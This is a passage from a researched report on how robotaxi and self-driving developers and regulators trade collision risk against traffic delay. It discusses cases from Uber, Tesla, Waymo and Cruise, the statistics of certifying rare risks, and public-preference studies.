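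Favarò and colleagues don't publish the targets and argue that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure. The board's decisions can still imply how much delay it accepts to avoid a collision. Suppose that over 10 million miles, a new version would prevent two more collisions but add 300 hours of delay to other traffic. If everything else were equal, approving it would mean accepting 150 hours of delay for each collision avoided. The board might never calculate this figure, and a different board could reject the new version on the same evidence.

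### Fewer deaths may not be enough

Koopman and Widen accept that automated vehicles should cause less harm than human drivers, but argue in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics* that this isn't sufficient, partly because total harm doesn't show who gets hurt. They quote the researcher Noah Goodall, who doubted that people would accept vehicles that killed 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians.

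Koopman and Widen also think a good average safety record shouldn't excuse negligence. A human driver who has saved a thousand lives still has to answer for killing someone at a red light. Applying this standard to automated vehicles can add delay. Tesla recalled a driving system that rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. If a fleet saved two seconds this way at each of a million stop signs, it would save about 560 hours. Koopman and Widen would reject the practice even if a study found that it prevented enough rear-end collisions to make the roads safer overall, because the vehicle would be breaking the law by design.

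A regulator can often require both fewer deaths overall and protection for each group, because engineers can usually make a vehicle stop at stop signs or slow down near pedestrians without giving up its advantage in other situations. If the overall benefit can't be separated from the added risk to pedestrians, a supporter of positive risk balance could seriously object that refusing Goodall's vehicle would mean 900 more deaths, and that the people who would have survived deserve as much concern as the pedestrians. Where protecting vulnerable people does reduce the total benefit, Koopman and Widen still favour limits on shifting risk to them, and they acknowledge that some lives may be lost as a result.

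The total can also make the driving software look safer than it is. If new vehicles have automatic emergency braking and most older cars don't, the new vehicles may crash less than average even if the software drives worse than a person would in the same vehicle. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. They cite an analysis by Goodall in which turning on one automation feature was associated with an estimated 11% rise in crashes, although the cars still had a much better record than the national fleet.

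### When stopping for safety endangers other people

A vehicle that can't interpret its surroundings will often stop, which may keep it from hitting anything but put others at risk. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen describe robotaxis that immobilised themselves in San Francisco and got in the way of emergency crews. The fire department eventually reported 74 incidents of robotaxi interference, including vehicles entering emergency scenes. Nobody has definitively shown that any of these incidents harmed a person, and the count doesn't measure how often human drivers cause similar problems. But firefighters dealing with a stuck robotaxi have less time for the emergency.

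An emergency stop can also cause a collision directly. In one case, a robotaxi predicted that a speeding oncoming car would turn, and began a left turn in front of it. The car went straight, the robotaxi stopped in its lane, and the two collided, injuring several people. Waiting for the car to pass would have delayed the robotaxi by a few seconds, and clearing the junction might have been safer than stopping in it.

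Koopman and Widen therefore want safety engineers to count what happens after a stop, including collisions from behind and delays to emergency services. Their proposed definition of a loss includes "negative societal externalities" as well as injuries and damage. They would describe safety as meeting a set of constraints, of which low overall risk is only one. One constraint might require a vehicle to leave the traffic lanes whenever a fire engine approached with its lights on, even if the vehicle's software detected no danger of a collision. Another might keep robotaxis off a road where one was already stuck.

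This definition handles the problem of the fire engine better than a general penalty for delay would, because 30 seconds can matter far more to someone in a burning house than to a commuter. It is less useful for the commuter, because it is so broad that an ordinary queue behind a cautious robotaxi could also count as a loss, and it sets no limit on how long the queue may last.

### The rules at the end of 2026

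Britain has no final Statement of Safety Principles yet. The government published its draft in June 2026 and by October was preparing to analyse the responses, according to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* (2026). Parliament still has to approve the final version, which the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) expects ministers to present in 2027. Companies in the pilot scheme already have to show that their systems are at least as safe as a competent and careful driver, as Mondaq's *Self-driving Vehicles Take To The Road* explains.

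In June 2026, the United Nations' vehicle regulations forum adopted UN Regulation No. 185 on automated driving systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a service that tracks vehicle rules. The Department for Transport expected it to come into force in early 2027. Manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk and keep reporting on the systems' performance after release (UN News, 2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that a related global regulation, which a UN working party approved in draft in January, relies on a safety case instead of a single performance figure.

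The UN rules address delay more explicitly than the British draft does. Paragraph 6.1.2.3 of the draft UN regulation dealt with "unreasonable disruption" to traffic, applying the same adjective to delay as to risk. The drafters hadn't settled how to interpret the phrase. In spring 2026 the drafting group was considering replacing "prevent normal interaction" with "allow normal interaction" in its guidance, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A revised version of the whole guidance document came before the UN working party in September, after the regulation was adopted.

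California has the most specific rules on stopped vehicles. Its Vehicle Code forbids drivers to stop in a way that blocks the normal and reasonable movement of traffic, unless the stop is necessary for safe operation or to comply with the law. A 2024 state law, AB 1777, added duties for driverless fleets from July 2026. Police can issue a company a notice of noncompliance when its vehicle breaks a traffic rule. Emergency officials can also tell a company to keep its fleet out of an area, and the company must direct its vehicles to leave or avoid it within two minutes. The two-minute limit covers access for emergency services, not the delay that a robotaxi may cause other drivers on an ordinary day.

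The exception for stops that are "necessary for safe operation" is hard to apply to a machine. When a power cut turns off the traffic lights, a competent driver treats the junction as an all-way stop and carries on. A robotaxi that can't work out what to do may be right to stay where it is, given its own limitations. But if necessity depended on those limitations, the least capable vehicles would have the most freedom to block the road. The law can avoid this by comparing the robotaxi with a careful and competent driver, who would not have needed to stop for so long.

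## How have companies and regulators set the balance on public roads?

Traffic law allows such a wide range between driving too fast and too slowly that companies have mostly decided for themselves how to balance safety and progress. They usually did this in the details of their software, and the public found out after a crash or a recall.

### Uber's one-second wait

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to step in if needed. According to the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2019), the car's system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to bicycle to unknown object and back. Each time, it discarded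 her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to then hold back hard braking for one second, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, because Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. After that second, the car was to brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound a warning and slow gently. The warning sounded 0.2 seconds before the car struck the pedestrian at 39 mph.

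The wait spared passengers and following traffic some needless emergency stops, but at 43 mph the car travelled about 19 m during it. Braking at once, at Uber's limit of 7 m/s², would still have been too late to avoid her, but by a rough calculation it would have cut the impact speed to a little over 20 mph. The wait is at least understandable as a way to handle false detections. The rule applied after it is much harder to defend, because braking hard lowers the impact speed even when a collision can't be avoided.

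Uber's self-driving division made this choice and relied on the operator to intervene. It also switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while the car drove itself. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. Uber removed the one-second wait after the crash.

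### Rolling stops and "Mad Max"

Tesla's rolling stops, the earlier example of breaking the law by design, were a more deliberate choice. Tesla's January 2022 recall report listed the conditions under which its supervised driving system could pass an all-way stop sign without stopping. The car had to be within the speed cap, every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less, and the system had to have detected no relevant cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

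In 2020, Tesla introduced a feature that let its cars roll through stop signs. It saved the driver a second or two at each junction, and the added risk fell mostly on anyone the cameras had missed. After two meetings with the federal regulator NHTSA, Tesla agreed to disable the feature in about 54,000 cars. Tesla knew of no crashes that the feature had caused, but NHTSA didn't need evidence of one to act, because the law requires a full stop even when the junction is empty.

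In October 2025 Tesla added a speed profile called "Mad Max" to the same system. The release notes described it as faster than the existing "Hurry" profile, with more frequent lane changes. Tesla also offered a "Sloth" profile for people who wanted slower driving with fewer lane changes. NHTSA said it was in contact with Tesla about the new profile and that the person behind the wheel remained fully responsible for obeying traffic law.

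A menu like this lets customers make part of the decision. If a faster profile raises the speed from 65 to 75 mph over 20 miles of freeway, the driver arrives two and a half minutes earlier, and the risk of a fatal crash rises by 77% under the fourth-power rule of thumb. The driver may think being on time is worth the added risk, but that risk also affects people in the next lane, who save no time.

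### Waymo becomes more assertive

Waymo has moved in the same direction, but it made the decision itself instead of offering passengers a choice of driving styles. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* mentions reports that the company had made its driving algorithms more aggressive so that its cars would drive confidently, and that this may have led to rasher behaviour. A Waymo product director told the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that the change was necessary for expanding in a city as busy as San Francisco. The company wanted cars that don't get stuck. Outsiders can't easily judge how many seconds this saves per trip or how much risk it adds.

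The school bus recall of December 2025 is much better documented. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that the manufacturer fills in, Waymo explains that its cars have features to avoid holding up priority vehicles such as public and school buses. These features could make a car that had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights move again to get out of the bus's way, while children might still be crossing.

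Nobody at Waymo seems to have chosen this trade-off. The features had been in place for some time without causing trouble. A software release in August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users would do, and with the new predictions it treated cars as impeding a bus when they should have stayed where they were. The rule about delay and the prediction update were each reasonable enough, but together they made cars risk hitting a child to save a bus driver a few seconds, which no sensible person would do.

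Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in incidents where its cars illegally passed school buses. The company's Field Safety Committee ordered a fix outside the normal release schedule, and cars received it between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December the Safety Board decided on a recall after reviewing, among other things, how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

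The fix may not have worked. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into nearly 3,000 Waymo vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Most of the violations NHTSA is looking into happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

A similar rule led to a worse outcome for Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull out of traffic, as is normally considerate after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless operation, and Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they respond to collisions.

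### Delay for everyone else

Companies have good reasons to keep their cars from blocking traffic. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes, and the company suspended its service.

Waymo explained the stoppages in a post a few days later. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as an all-way stop, as the law requires, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to go. Waymo had added this check out of caution when the fleet was small. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday, but so many requested confirmation at once that the requests backed up. For example, if a hundred cars send requests at the same moment and ten people take 30 seconds to answer each one, the last car would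 block its junction for five minutes.

When a single car pauses at a dark junction to check with a human, it causes little delay and might prevent a crash. In a power cut, all the cars pause together, so an estimate of the delay based on ordinary days would have been far too low. Waymo said that it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross more decisively. This reduces the delay but slightly increases the risk at each dark junction, unless the human answers had never made crossing safer.

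Official counts of obstruction mostly cover emergencies. San Francisco's fire department reported the 74 incidents of interference mentioned earlier, but that count doesn't measure how much time firefighters lost. CBS News reports that Waymo's cars also disrupted traffic around the city's Fourth of July fireworks.

When police officers direct traffic by hand, there is the opposite danger that a car will move when it should wait. One of Waymo's recalls of November 2026 followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. The car followed the officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. The Straits Times reports that Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

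### Thirty-four minutes against fifteen

In the best-known comparison of trip times, Forbes tested Waymo against UberX and Lyft over 50 rides in Los Angeles, at different places and from morning to evening. Driving Vision News' *Self-Driving Waymos Cost More, Take Twice as Long* (2024) reported the test in November, a year before Waymo's passengers could use freeways in Los Angeles. Futurism gives the averages.

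| | Waymo | Human-driven ride-hailing |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for pickup | 7.2 min | 3.4 min |
| Trip time | 33:58 | 15:20 |
| Price before tip | $37.64 | $28.14 |

Including the wait, a trip took about 41 minutes with Waymo and about 19 with Uber or Lyft. The trip times appear to be the apps' arrival estimates rather than measured times, so part of the gap could come from differences in how the companies estimate.

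Waymo's cars keep to speed limits, but that explains only part of why a trip takes more than twice as long as with a ride-hailing driver. Waymo's *Past the limit* (2023), a ten-day study of traffic in San Francisco and Phoenix, found vehicles speeding up to 47% of the time. But even if every ride-hailing driver did 45 mph wherever the limit was 35, and never stopped at a light, a car that kept to 35 on the same route would take 19 minutes and 43 seconds. The extra time would be less than a quarter of the gap.

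Most of the remaining difference probably came from the route. A newsletter from TWU, the American transport workers' union, reports that Forbes blamed Waymo's lack of highway access and its habit of dropping people some way from their destinations. The union represents human drivers and has an interest in the result, but it also cites a 2024 Washington Post finding that Waymo's rides still took longer in San Francisco, where fewer rides need a highway. The San Francisco delay is a better guide than the 18 minutes in Los Angeles to how much time cautious driving adds, though pickup points and detours could contribute to it too.

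When Waymo opened freeways to passengers in November 2025, it said they would shorten rides by up to 50%, TechCrunch reported. Half of 33:58 is about 17 minutes, close to the human figure. This fits the idea that the route mattered most, although 50% was the best case and Waymo was advertising a new service.

California's trip records don't show whether freeway access makes trips faster. *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles* finds that the average distance with passengers on board has grown since mid-2025, probably because of freeways and expansion into the suburbs, but longer trips aren't necessarily faster. To find out, someone would have to request the same trips with freeways allowed and forbidden, and time human drivers on both routes. The suspension of freeway service in November 2026 has unintentionally created the no-freeway half of that comparison.

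### What Waymo's crash record can show

The extra time may have made passengers much safer. Waymo publishes crash figures for its driverless miles, which reached 271.3 million by the end of June 2026.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

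Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, regardless of fault. It takes human crash rates from police records in the same cities and adjusts them to reflect the areas where its cars drive most. People don't report about a third of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate, but it does not make this correction for serious-injury crashes or crashes in which an airbag deployed. The human benchmarks exclude freeways.

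The top row shows the most striking result but rests on the fewest events. Waymo's figures imply about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but the exact percentage could easily change. Crash risk also depends on time as well as place. Waymo (2026) found that fatal crash rates among human drivers rise sharply late at night and at weekends, and it now builds benchmarks matched by time.

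The figures don't separate the effects of cautious driving from those of good driving. By the fourth-power rule, a fleet that drove 10% slower than people on the same streets would have about 34% fewer fatal crashes. To get a 95% reduction from speed alone, it would have to drive at less than half their speed. Most of the benefit must therefore come from something other than lower speed, such as the absence of drunk driving and phone use. This record doesn't show that passengers must accept much delay to be safe.

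The types of crash reveal more about delay. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, and 93% fewer with pedestrians. It had only 48% fewer in which one vehicle hit another from behind, and these make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. A car that brakes early and often risks being hit from behind, but the published totals don't show how many of these crashes Waymo's braking caused.

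*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a smaller, independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reached a similar conclusion using crash reports from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes, then judged which of the rest an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Their injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost exactly Waymo's own figure.

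The results varied by city. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS did its own analysis, but it relied on crash reports written by the companies and mileage that Waymo supplies voluntarily. Other companies don't supply their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. An analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) shows why rates matter, since accidents involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, while its crash rate per million miles fell.

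### Opening and closing the freeways

Waymo's use of freeways is the clearest case of a company and then a regulator publicly changing the balance between safety and progress. The dates come mainly from Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and from CBS News and Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

| Date | Event | Who decided |
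|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Freeway rides open in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix | Waymo |
| April 2026 | Six cars pass ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix; Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved its response to closures | Field Safety Committee |
| May 2026 | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area on one day; Waymo pauses freeway rides | Field Safety Committee |
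| 8 June 2026 | Recall of 3,871 vehicles | Safety Board |
| 25 June 2026 | Freeway rides begin to return | Waymo |
| 1 October – 9 November 2026 | Eleven incidents in closed lanes | – |
| 11 November 2026 | Ban from all California freeways | California DMV |
| Mid-November 2026 | Suspension in the other states | Waymo |
| 19 November 2026 | New recall over closed lanes, covering 4,488 vehicles | Waymo |

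Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* dates the return to July, but Waymo's own filing gives 25 June.

In its 2 July filing for the June recall, Waymo attributed the incursions partly to software "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". A car on a freeway has reason not to stop suddenly, since the traffic behind it may be doing 65 mph, but the software gave that kind of danger too much weight relative to the danger to people working behind the cones. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one such car in May, told CBS News that it sped up among the construction signs and that he thought he was going to die.

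Waymo had a similar problem with flooded lanes. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's cars might slow but not stop for a lane that looked too flooded to cross on faster roads.

The June remedy changed the priorities and made cars slow down whenever they detected that they might be in a construction zone, a delay passengers would hardly have noticed. It didn't prevent further incidents. On 5 November three Waymos entered a closed construction area on Route 101, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were running a traffic break on Interstate 280. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, describes a traffic break as a rolling roadblock. Rivers adds that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past.

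Waymo had previously decided each time when its cars were safe enough to return, but California's DMV will now make that decision. The DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, but it has not publicly said what rate of incursions would be low enough. At the end of November 2026, Waymo was still working on a fix, and its only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

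That remedy makes trips longer. Waymo had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas, according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). The suspension probably inconveniences airport passengers most. Koopman, the safety engineer, said people can still reach San Francisco's airport on surface streets, "but it's not a lot of fun".

### Are surface streets safer per trip?

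Avoiding the freeway would usually be a mistake for a human driver, because surface streets are more dangerous and make the trip longer. But Waymo's record on surface streets is far better than a human's, and its freeway record includes a failure that human drivers usually make less often.

A rough calculation shows that the answer depends on how many trips use freeways and how often an incursion injures someone. Waymo provides over half a million trips a week. If a tenth of them used freeways, which is a guess, the eleven incursions between 1 October and 9 November would amount to one for every 26,000 freeway trips. If the alternative to each freeway trip is ten miles on surface streets at Waymo's published crash rates, the incursions alone would cause as many injury crashes as the surface-street driving if about one in six injured someone. They would cause as many serious-injury crashes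 if about one in 350 seriously injured someone.

Nobody was hurt in the eleven incidents. That would happen about 13% of the time even if the true chance of an injury in each were one in six, so it is only weak evidence against the higher threshold and almost no evidence about the lower one. A car that hit someone on foot at freeway speed would probably cause more than minor injuries. If avoiding serious harm matters most, surface streets could well be safer for now, and including other kinds of freeway crash would strengthen the case for them. The calculation would change if many passengers stopped using Waymo and took the freeway with a human driver instead.

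The same calculation can include the delay. *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* reports that a typical trip carries 1.4 passengers. If each of those 50,000 weekly trips takes 15 minutes longer, the suspension adds about 17,500 hours of passenger travel time a week. At the official American exchange rate of 628,000 hours per death, the suspension is worth that delay if it prevents at least one death every 36 weeks. At the autumn's rate, Waymo's cars would have entered closed lanes about 70 times in that period. The suspension is therefore justified by this measure if at least one in 70 incursions would have killed someone, or a somewhat smaller share once injuries are counted.

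## What stands in the way of a formal definition?

The case for keeping Waymo off the freeways depends on how many incursions into closed lanes would kill someone, which nobody knows. The other methods have similar problems. Whether engineers use a price, a weight, a risk limit or an assumption about pedestrians, somebody has to know how large a very small risk is, what to measure delay against, whose risk counts and whether the public would agree. Whoever sets the definition may also have to defend it in court.

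### Risks too small to count

On the street with parked cars, the 14-second delay is worth accepting only if it lowers the chance of a death by at least 6 in a billion. If one trip down the street at the faster speed carries less risk than that, slowing down can't be worth it. An engineer might try to settle this by counting deaths at the faster speed.

Statisticians have a shortcut for this, called the rule of three. If each passage carries a risk *p*, the chance of *n* passages without a death is

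(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n·p),

which falls to 5% when n·p is about 3. After *n* passages without a death, the engineer can therefore be 95% confident that the risk is below 3/n. For a risk of 6 in a billion, *n* is 500 million. A fleet making 100,000 such passages a day would need nearly 14 years.

A vehicle whose true risk was below the limit would often fail. If the risk were 3 in a billion, half the limit, the fleet would have a 78% chance of at least one death in 500 million passages, and a single death would raise the number of passages required to about 790 million.

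RAND's figure of 275 million miles comes from applying the same rule to the American average of about one death per 100 million miles. Scientific American's *When It Comes to Safety, Autonomous Cars Are Still "Teen Drivers"* reports that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If nobody died, the result would show only that the cars were no deadlier than human drivers. Waymo's fleet has now driven nearly as far, but with many versions of its software, and a strict tester would restart the count with each version.

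Collecting enough driving is even harder for the street with parked cars. Five hundred million passages of 200 m come to only 62 million miles, but every mile has to be on a street like this one. A fleet that did 1% of its driving on such streets would have to cover about 6 billion miles in total. The physicist Alvin Weinberg described the same difficulty with nuclear reactors in 1972, noting that nobody could run 1,000 of them for 10,000 years to count the accidents.

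Counting near misses shortens the wait. If one in fifty children hit at 28 km/h dies, as assumed earlier, about 10 million passages in which no child steps out too close for the faster car to stop would be enough. The same fleet could complete them in a little over three months. But if one in ten actually dies, the risk is five times as high as the engineer thinks. The log also leaves out near misses with children whom the vehicle's sensors or software failed to notice.

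Simulation can make rare events common. The tester draws dangerous situations far more often than they occur in reality and then corrects for it, a technique called importance sampling. If *p(x)* is the real frequency of a situation *x*, *q(x)* its frequency in the simulator and *h(x)* the harm that results, the estimated risk over *N* runs is

R = (1/N)·Σ h(xᵢ)·p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

If simulated children step out 1,000 times as often as real ones, each simulated death counts as a thousandth of a death. Feng and colleagues reported in 2023 that training the surrounding traffic to create dangerous encounters made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. The weak point is *p(x)*, the assumed probability of each situation on real roads. If real children step out twice as often as the tester assumed, the estimate is half the true risk, however many simulations are run.

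The best available way to estimate the risk is to combine three sources. Fleet data show how often children step out, simulations show how hard the car would hit them, and crash records show how many would die. If each of these numbers could be wrong by a factor of two, their product could be wrong by a factor of eight. That is accurate enough to choose between 30 km/h and 19 km/h outside a school, where the difference in risk is probably large, but not to certify a risk of 6 in a billion.

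### Delay compared with what?

Delay is far easier to measure than risk once someone has chosen a baseline. A vehicle that drives down the 200 m street at 19 km/h takes 37.9 seconds, but its delay depends on the baseline travel time.

| Baseline | Time for 200 m | Delay at 19 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Legal limit of 50 km/h | 14.4 s | 23.5 s |
| Human driver on an empty street, at 40 km/h | 18.0 s | 19.9 s |
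| Human traffic at the end of the school day, at 15 km/h | 48.0 s | none |

Each baseline has a drawback. The legal limit is a maximum, and few careful drivers would reach it here. An empty street leaves out the people who make caution necessary. Human traffic is the most realistic comparison, but it includes speeding and changes as the robotaxi fleet grows. If half the cars on a street are cautious robotaxis, the drivers behind them slow down too, and the measured delay shrinks even though everyone arrives later.

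German law illustrates the problem of prohibiting harm without a baseline to measure it against. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025), vehicles with autonomous driving functions must not harm road safety or traffic flow, and authorities must revoke a permit if it becomes apparent that a negative effect on either can't be ruled out. The review considers the safety demand contradictory, because even a vehicle in its lowest-risk state still poses some risk. The demand on traffic flow has the same defect, because almost any vehicle that stops for a pedestrian delays somebody. For safety, German law elsewhere calls for test evidence of an improvement over human-driven vehicles, which at least provides a comparison.

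An engineer who uses an exchange rate can mostly avoid this problem, because the baseline cancels out when the planner compares two options. Choosing 19 km/h over 30 km/h adds 14 seconds whatever the baseline. The baseline matters when somebody sets a limit on delay, as the German rules do, or wants to publish how much delay a fleet causes.

How much a second of delay matters is harder to settle. A passenger catching an hourly train might arrive at any point in a ten-minute window around its departure. Fourteen more seconds on the road raise the chance of missing the train by 2.3 percentage points, and missing it means an hour's wait. The expected loss is therefore 84 seconds, six times the delay itself. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* recommends research on such cases, including whether a car should speed when its passenger has a serious medical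 condition or a connection to catch.

A robotaxi company can't observe how urgent a trip is, and if it asked, most passengers would soon learn to exaggerate. An average price for time is therefore probably good enough for ordinary trips, but ambulances and fire engines still need their own rule.

### Passengers save the time, pedestrians take the risk

A passenger who claims to be in a hurry is also asking for other people, such as the child on the street with parked cars, to be put in more danger. A human driver who speeds shares some of that danger by being in the car, but the company's engineers, who choose an autonomous car's speed, do not.

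In *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Menon and Alexander start from the British legal requirement to reduce a system's risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable. Several designs can meet this requirement while dividing the remaining risk differently. Choosing between them is an ethical decision, and developers have had no established way to record it. Menon and Alexander propose a risk profile, where the developer explains how and why they traded one risk against another.

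Their earlier work defined two basic profiles. Under *fairness in improvement*, the developer tries to reduce every risk by the same amount, and under *fairness in outcome*, to bring every risk down to the same level. An invented example, with risks in expected deaths per billion passages, shows the difference.

| | Passengers | Pedestrians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 4 | 10 | 14 |
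| Fairness in improvement | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Fairness in outcome | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Both new designs prevent six deaths, so a regulator who looked only at the total couldn't distinguish them, but their passengers would probably face different delays. The developer might protect passengers with better airbags, which don't slow the trip. Protecting pedestrians is more likely to require driving slowly past parked cars, so fairness in outcome would probably add more delay.

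Neither profile determines how much delay is enough, because each only divides up a reduction in risk after somebody has chosen its size. "The same level" is also ambiguous. A child who plays on the pavement for an hour may be near a hundred passing cars, while each passenger rides past once. Equal risk per passage would leave that child in much more danger than any one passenger.

Menon and Alexander suggest describing each risk by who bears it, what causes it, and how far away and how soon the harm occurs. Including distance and timing captures delays that a collision count misses, such as when a traffic jam holds up an ambulance several streets away. They leave building realistic risk profiles to later work, so developers don't yet have a worked example to follow.

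One defence of unequal risk is that the same people are passengers at some times and pedestrians at others, and everyone gains from faster trips. This works reasonably well for adults who both walk and ride, but a seven-year-old on a busy street may bear the risk every day and never order a robotaxi. The simplest partial answer, which a developer can adopt now, is to give a pedestrian's death the same weight as a passenger's when calculating the vehicle's speed, whether or not the pedestrian is a customer. Koopman and Widen want a limit on shifting risk to vulnerable people, which would go further.

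Menon and Alexander also want developers to tell both passengers and pedestrians when a design puts passengers' safety first. They acknowledge that pedestrians never explicitly agreed to the risk from human drivers either, and don't know how selfish the next driver will be. But a company knows its own settings and can disclose them.

### How far do people disagree?

People might disagree so much about how much risk and delay to accept that no setting could have public support. Researchers have asked people about this in several experiments, though mostly about risk rather than delay.

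Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, surveyed 1,807 people in Germany. Each participant saw one of 29 situations in which a self-driving car travelled between two other road users, and chose the car's sideways position from 99 options. Any collision would kill everyone involved. The middle position minimised the chance of a collision, so if participants cared only about avoiding collisions, they would all have chosen it.

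On average, participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more people in it, by about two steps for each additional person. When they imagined themselves inside the self-driving car, the shift was 1.6 steps per person, but the difference was not statistically significant. They seemed willing to accept a slightly higher risk to themselves to protect a larger group. In a follow-up with 108 of the participants, 92% knew that the middle was the safest place for their own car, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the result.

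The fit of the published regression implies that individual answers varied around the average with a standard deviation of about 19 steps, far more than the effect of an extra person. Part of this variation looks like real disagreement, but part is imprecision. When 51 people in the follow-up placed the car where they thought they would be safest, a question with a right answer, their answers still had a standard deviation of about 12 steps.

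Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, repeated the exercise with almost 11,000 people in eight countries and found strikingly similar preferences across them. In every country, the vast majority did not simply minimise the probability of an accident. This weakens the argument that each country needs its own ethics of risk, although people within a country could still disagree widely.

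In the experiments, participants never had to accept a delay to protect anyone, because moving a car sideways takes no time. The choices were also hypothetical, and Krügel and Uhl suggest repeating the study with participants who lose money when "their" car crashes.

In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) studied whole manoeuvres. The team, most of whom worked at the self-driving company Motional, showed pairs of simulated videos to 65 people who had driven in North America. In each pair, a car handled the same situation in two ways, and the team asked which was more reasonable. They collected 40,560 answers about 1,682 pairs.

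| Share of people who chose the more popular video | Number of pairs | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 180 | 11% |
| 60–70% | 146 | 9% |
| 70–80% | 325 | 19% |
| 80–90% | 268 | 16% |
| 90–100% | 763 | 45% |

People largely agreed on nearly half the pairs and split almost evenly on about a tenth. The researchers chose many of the situations for their difficult trade-offs, so everyday driving would probably produce more agreement.

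The team also tested a rulebook of the kind described earlier, which experts had written without seeing the answers. It matched the crowd's overall preference in 78.9% of the pairs it could rank, compared with 84.1% for the median participant. One failure shows why strict priority is difficult. Under the rulebook, a brief drift onto the wrong side of the road was worse than passing far too close to a vehicle on the right, but all 14 people who saw that pair disagreed. In another pair, nobody preferred the car that changed lanes to leave more room for pedestrians who weren't on the road. The team concluded the crowd found this too cautious.

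That is some evidence that people dislike needless caution, but none of the study's 14 rules concerned progress, and Helou and colleagues note that people find speed hard to judge from a simulation. *Revealed Multi-Objective Utility Aggregation in Human Driving* (2023) infers drivers' objectives, including progress, from how they drive. It tests whether their choices fit a weighted sum of safety and progress or a satisficing rule, and estimates the parameters separately for different traffic situations. Such estimates describe how people drive, including their misjudgements of time and risk.

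A more direct method would be to ask riders how many extra minutes they would accept for a stated reduction in risk. Rizzi and Ortúzar did something similar for ordinary cars in Chile in 2003, asking people to choose between routes that differed in toll, travel time and the yearly number of fatal crashes. Such answers give an exchange rate between time and risk without first converting either to money. A robotaxi version would be harder to design, because few people can tell a risk of 1 in 10 million from 1 in 100 million, and because riders would be answering on behalf of pedestrians as well as themselves.

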